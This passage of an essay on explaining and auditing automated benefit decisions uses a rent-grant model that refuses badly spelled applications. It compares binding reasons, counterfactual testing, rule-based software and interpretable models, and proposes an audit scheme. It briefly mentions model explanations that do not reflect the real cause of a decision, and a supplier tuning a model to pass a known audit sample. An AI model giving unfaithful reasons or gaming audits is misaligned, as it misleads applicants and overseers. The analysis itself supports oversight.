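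Binding reasons are harder to fake. Finland uses a version of this standard for automated statements on jobseekers' right to unemployment benefit. The agency KEHA Centre published its decision to introduce the system as *Automated decision-making* (2024). According to that decision, an authority may automate a matter where the law leaves room for interpretation if it has a well-established practice of always resolving such cases the same way. Officials must first write that practice into the processing rules.

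A language model's chain of thought also comes before its decision, but that order means little if the answer is already fixed internally. The useful part of the standard is the comparison between cases. Suppose the model rejects an application and records as its reason that photographed reminders don't prove arrears. The city searches its files and finds 200 applications with a photograph as the only proof. The model approved 60 of them, so it did not apply that reason consistently. It approved 55 of the 120 well-spelled applications and only 5 of the 80 badly spelled ones.

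This pattern suggests that spelling has an influence but doesn't prove it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a similar mistake about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS could have produced a similar pattern without using race itself. Similarly, badly spelled letters might come with blurrier photographs, which could explain the pattern here even if spelling had no influence.

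The city would need a searchable archive and staff to judge which cases are similar. Vague reasons are the main weakness, since "insufficient evidence" fits almost any refusal. But if the city is actually held to a precise reason in every similar case, spelling can no longer change the result, and it matters much less whether the model's explanation is faithful. The rent refusal fails this standard if the city accepted the same kind of photograph from people who spell well.

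Mayne and colleagues designed their measure of predictive explanations for research, and it is hard to turn into a legal pass mark. On their scale, a pass mark of 10% would approve all 18 models they tested, and one of 40% would reject them all. For the rent grant, it would make more sense to require an accuracy of, say, 95% on cases that the published rules don't settle. Running the model is cheap, but staff would have to collect suitable pairs of cases. The standard also can't be used to judge a single refusal. The test would show that the rent letter was misleading only if it included a copy of the application with corrected spelling, which a reader of the letter would wrongly expect the model to refuse too.

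The tested-grounds standard applies Hadfield's demand that illegitimate factors not decide a case. Matton and colleagues tested explanations this way. Suppose, as before, that correcting the spelling lowers the rent application's refusal rate from 90% to 20%, and that adding a bank statement lowers it to 5%. The cited ground passes because better proof changes the result, but the refusal fails the standard because spelling also changes it.

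This standard needs the right model version, many runs and a list of forbidden factors. It misses any factor that isn't on the list. The tester also has to correct all the cited defects together, because correcting only one won't change the decision when each is enough for a refusal on its own.

None of the rules compared earlier requires mechanistic confirmation. It requires access to the model's internal workings and specialists who may spend hours on one refusal and learn nothing. Hadfield's brain scan argument is a fair objection to using it routinely, since an internal cause isn't in itself a reason. But Hadfield makes an exception where a legal rule depends on causes. If the applicant claims that the model inferred a foreign origin from the spelling, evidence about that inference could decide the dispute. In the rent refusal, experts could confirm that spelling mattered, but finding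 no evidence of this wouldn't prove that it didn't.

### Letting published rules decide

Software that applies written rules can explain a decision by reporting the steps it followed. For the rent grant, it would report that 1,340 euros is below the 1,500-euro limit, that the arrears are not documented, and that the rules therefore require a refusal. The report is faithful because those steps produced the result.

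Translating law into software takes work, though perhaps less than a city might expect. *Catala* (2021) presents a programming language for writing each piece of code beside the legal text it implements. Programmers and lawyers sit together, and the programmers write the code while the lawyers check that it matches the law. Merigoux (2022) describes using this method for French housing benefit, which is similar in subject to the rent grant but much more complicated. The rules filled 106 pages and became 7,000 lines of code. The team spent 50 hours programming in lawyer-programmer pairs and another 120 hours on legal research and other programming, for a total of 1.5 to 2 person-months.

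Changes in the law will add to this cost, and so will testing. *Catala* notes that lawyers have to write the test cases, and that tight budgets limit the number and quality of these tests.

The KEHA Centre's system runs on rules alone and excludes learning AI. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement when given a chance to be heard, an official has to look at it. For at least five years after a case closes, the agency can show which rules the system applied and where an official took part. The agency also tests the system and has named the people responsible for handling errors.

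The rent grant is harder because somebody has to judge whether a photographed reminder is good enough to document the arrears before the software can apply the rule. If a language model reads the whole application and enters "documented: no", spelling can influence that entry just as it influenced the original refusal. The software's report would then accurately show how the rule was applied, but to an unreliable entry. The letter might even be more convincing than before, because the city could truthfully state that published rules decided the case.

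The city can reduce the problem by asking the model narrower questions, such as whether the file contains a document from the landlord and what amount and date it shows. Officials would have to decide in advance, in a published rule, whether a dated photograph showing the amount owed counts as proof. A clerk could check each fact the model extracts against the photograph within seconds.

The city could also give the model only the reminder and withhold the covering letter. Spelling mistakes in the letter then couldn't affect what the model extracts, and nobody would need an experiment to show this. But the model would miss relevant facts in the letter, such as that the landlord asks for rent only by phone.

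The more facts a decision uses, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. Rudin notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs and that typing errors have sometimes affected bail decisions. If 1% of entries are wrong, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%. At the same error rate, a rent application with ten facts would contain an error 9.6% of the time, or in about 1,900 of 20,000 files. Many of these errors wouldn't change the result, but the others would lead to wrong decisions even if the rule were correct.

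Robbins argues that if people already know which considerations are acceptable, they don't need machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that people may know the considerations but not how much weight to give each, which matters in admissions or hiring. For the rent grant, Robbins seems right about the decision itself, since the city's published rules leave nothing to weigh once the facts are clear. The model is useful there because it can read thousands of untidy documents.

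Under this standard, the original refusal is invalid because the model made the whole decision. The photograph would go to a clerk unless the city had a rule for it.

### Replacing explanation altogether

Some philosophers would replace the explanation requirement with accuracy tests, human appeals and liability. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to protect people. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes.

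Babic and colleagues compare AI with paracetamol, which doctors trust on the basis of trials and regulation, although nobody fully understands how it works. They conclude that people can trust a reliable model they can't explain, as long as its use is ethically justifiable. Knowing how a system works may not increase trust anyway. For example, someone who learned that an otherwise fair system for allocating organs penalised drivers of red sports cars would trust it less, despite understanding it perfectly.

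Babic and Cohen's criticism of after-the-fact explanations, which they call "fool's gold", also supports this view. In their parole example, lawyers might spend months attacking the judge's supposed reliance on school certificates, which had nothing to do with the decision. Without that false explanation, they might have looked for the real reason.

For the rent grant, the city could measure the model's error rate, have a clerk make a new decision whenever someone appeals, and compensate people for wrong refusals. This might help the applicant, because a clerk who accepts the landlord's reminder would award the grant without anyone having to discover how spelling affected the model's decision.

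But perhaps few people will appeal. In the earlier example, the model wrongly refuses 80 of 20,000 applicants a year because of their spelling. That is 0.4% of all applicants, but 4% of the 2,000 who spell badly. If 5% of the 80 appeal, the city pays four people 900 euros each, or 3,600 euros in total, compared with 72,000 if every error were found. Liability therefore gives the city little reason to fix the model unless somebody finds the other 76.

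Accuracy also depends on the whole procedure, including the people in it. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites an experiment in which people tried to recognise deceptive hotel reviews with a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help (55.5%), because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 recruiters made worse choices with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. A clerk who hears appeals could likewise dismiss a correct answer from the model or put in too little effort. Deciding before seeing the model's answer would help.

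Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but they consider such cases too rare to support a general right. Such cases may be more common when a single model decides every case. A correct explanation of one refusal could expose the same flaw in the other 79, whereas a successful appeal corrects only one result. Testing the model could also expose the flaw, so this supports finding the real grounds for decisions, but not letters in particular.

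### When nobody can list the criteria

Cordasco and Véliz raise a different objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Defenders of a right to explanation often base it on people's interest in understanding and responding to decisions about them. An explanation serves that interest only if it is true and somebody can check it independently. Cordasco and Véliz argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker, whether a person or an AI, has to discover the right criteria along the way.

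Suppose the city has 100 places in a programme for tenants at risk of eviction. An experienced caseworker may recognise the families in most danger from small signs that are hard to put into words. If the caseworker can use only grounds that applicants can check, such as the number of missed payments, the places may go to families in less danger. The same trade-off could arise with a model trained on past evictions.

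Cordasco and Véliz conclude that people's interest in responding to decisions can't by itself support a general right to detailed explanations. They still think organisations owe such explanations where legality, fairness or trust requires them. Legality applies to nearly everything a public body does, so their argument weakens the case for explanation less in a benefits office than in a private firm. The rent grant also has fixed criteria, apart from the question of what counts as documentation.

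Rudin's main reply to such arguments is that interpretable models, meaning ones simple enough for people to follow, are often no less accurate. They can do as well as complicated models when the data consist of meaningful features. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid from messy records, including written trouble tickets, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Accuracy improved much more when the team could understand the results, correct the data and try again.

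Babic and Cohen describe a mathematical argument on the other side. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model can't be more accurate than the best model overall. It could be equally accurate, but perhaps nobody has found it yet. Buijsman notes that studies have not found a clear trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in practice.

Rudin's evidence mostly concerns data with named fields. Babic and colleagues favour interpretable models where they work, but consider them hard to build for text and images. The electricity project suggests a way to combine interpretable models with language models, since its most accurate models used meaningful features that the team had built from messy records. A city could use a language model to extract the facts and an interpretable model or written rules to decide the case. This doesn't answer Cordasco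 and Véliz's objection when the important signs can't be written down.

Babic and Cohen propose a presumption in favour of interpretable models, which an organisation could overcome with evidence that a complicated model suits the task better. For criminal justice and organ allocation, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for knowing the real reasons for a decision. Buijsman would allow opaque AI in a supporting role, as long as a human can explain the final decision without referring to the AI's output. In the rent case, the model could find the landlord's reminder in a long file, and a clerk would decide what it proves.

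### A worked combination

No single standard suits both a parking permit and a rent grant. The combination below grades cases by how much harm a wrong refusal would do and how much judgement the decision takes. It also requires every refusal to come with reasons the applicant can understand. It is only an illustration, and a real city would have to choose and defend its own pass marks.

| | Written rules settle the case | Somebody has to weigh evidence |
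|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | A model extracts the facts and software decides. Pass mark: no wrong result from a factual error in 59 random files. | The model may decide, under binding reasons and tested grounds. Pass mark: no failure in 59 random refusals, or in 59 more that contain a suspected forbidden factor. |
| **Serious loss** | The same design, but a clerk checks the facts before any refusal. Pass mark: no wrong result in 299 random files. | A clerk decides and records binding reasons. The model only extracts facts and finds similar cases. Pass mark: no important fact wrong or missing in 299 random files. |

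A parking permit belongs in the top left, and a street party permit belongs in the top right because someone has to weigh noise complaints. The rent grant belongs in the bottom row, on the left if the proof is clear and on the right if it is doubtful. As calculated earlier, samples of 59 and 299 cases without a failure support failure rate limits of 5% and 1%, respectively.

Under the tested grounds standard, the city runs three versions of each refused application through the model: the original, one that corrects all the cited defects, and one that corrects only the forbidden factor. Correcting the cited defects must lower the refusal rate by at least 50 percentage points, and correcting only the forbidden factor may change it by no more than 10 points.

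Fifty runs of each version would be too few for the 10-point limit. If the model refuses a file half the time at random, chance alone produces a gap of more than 10 points in about 27% of comparisons. With 400 runs of each version, that share falls to about 0.4%. If a letter fails, the city repeats the test once and counts only a second failure. Testing 118 letters this way takes 141,600 runs, which would cost about 1,400 euros at one cent per run.

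The combination doesn't let a model refuse a rent grant on the grounds that the evidence is doubtful. The tests can't rule out a forbidden factor that nobody thought of, and a family may lose its home before anyone notices it. Clerks may react to spelling too, so the city could correct it automatically before they read the letter. If 3,000 applications a year contain doubtful documents and each application takes 15 minutes to review, the clerks need 750 hours a year, about half a full-time job.

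This standard sets no minimum score for predictive explanations, but the city could use them to compare suppliers. The city would pay for mechanistic evidence only when a dispute depended on what the model had inferred about someone.

The supplier must announce every change to the model, and the city repeats the tests before using the new version. The city also repeats them when it changes the instructions or the published rules, and at least once a year because the applications may change. It keeps each old version for as long as people can challenge the decisions made with it.

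If a system fails, the city stops automated refusals of that type the same day and hands them to clerks. Approvals can continue if the fault only causes wrong refusals. Finnish law makes a similar distinction. According to KEHA Centre, automated decisions usually require a right to redress, but not when they simply grant a person's claim.

The city then looks for earlier applicants harmed by the same fault. If spelling caused the failure, the city corrects the spelling in all 800 badly spelled applications that the model refused that year and runs them again. A clerk reviews every case in which the result changes, and the city pays the grant from the original date to anyone who qualified. After fixing the fault, the city draws a new sample, because a supplier could adjust the model to pass the old one.

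A single applicant can also start this process. If the system approves a corrected copy of a refused letter in repeated runs, a clerk decides that application again, and the city tests a sample of similar refusals even if the system passed its last audit.
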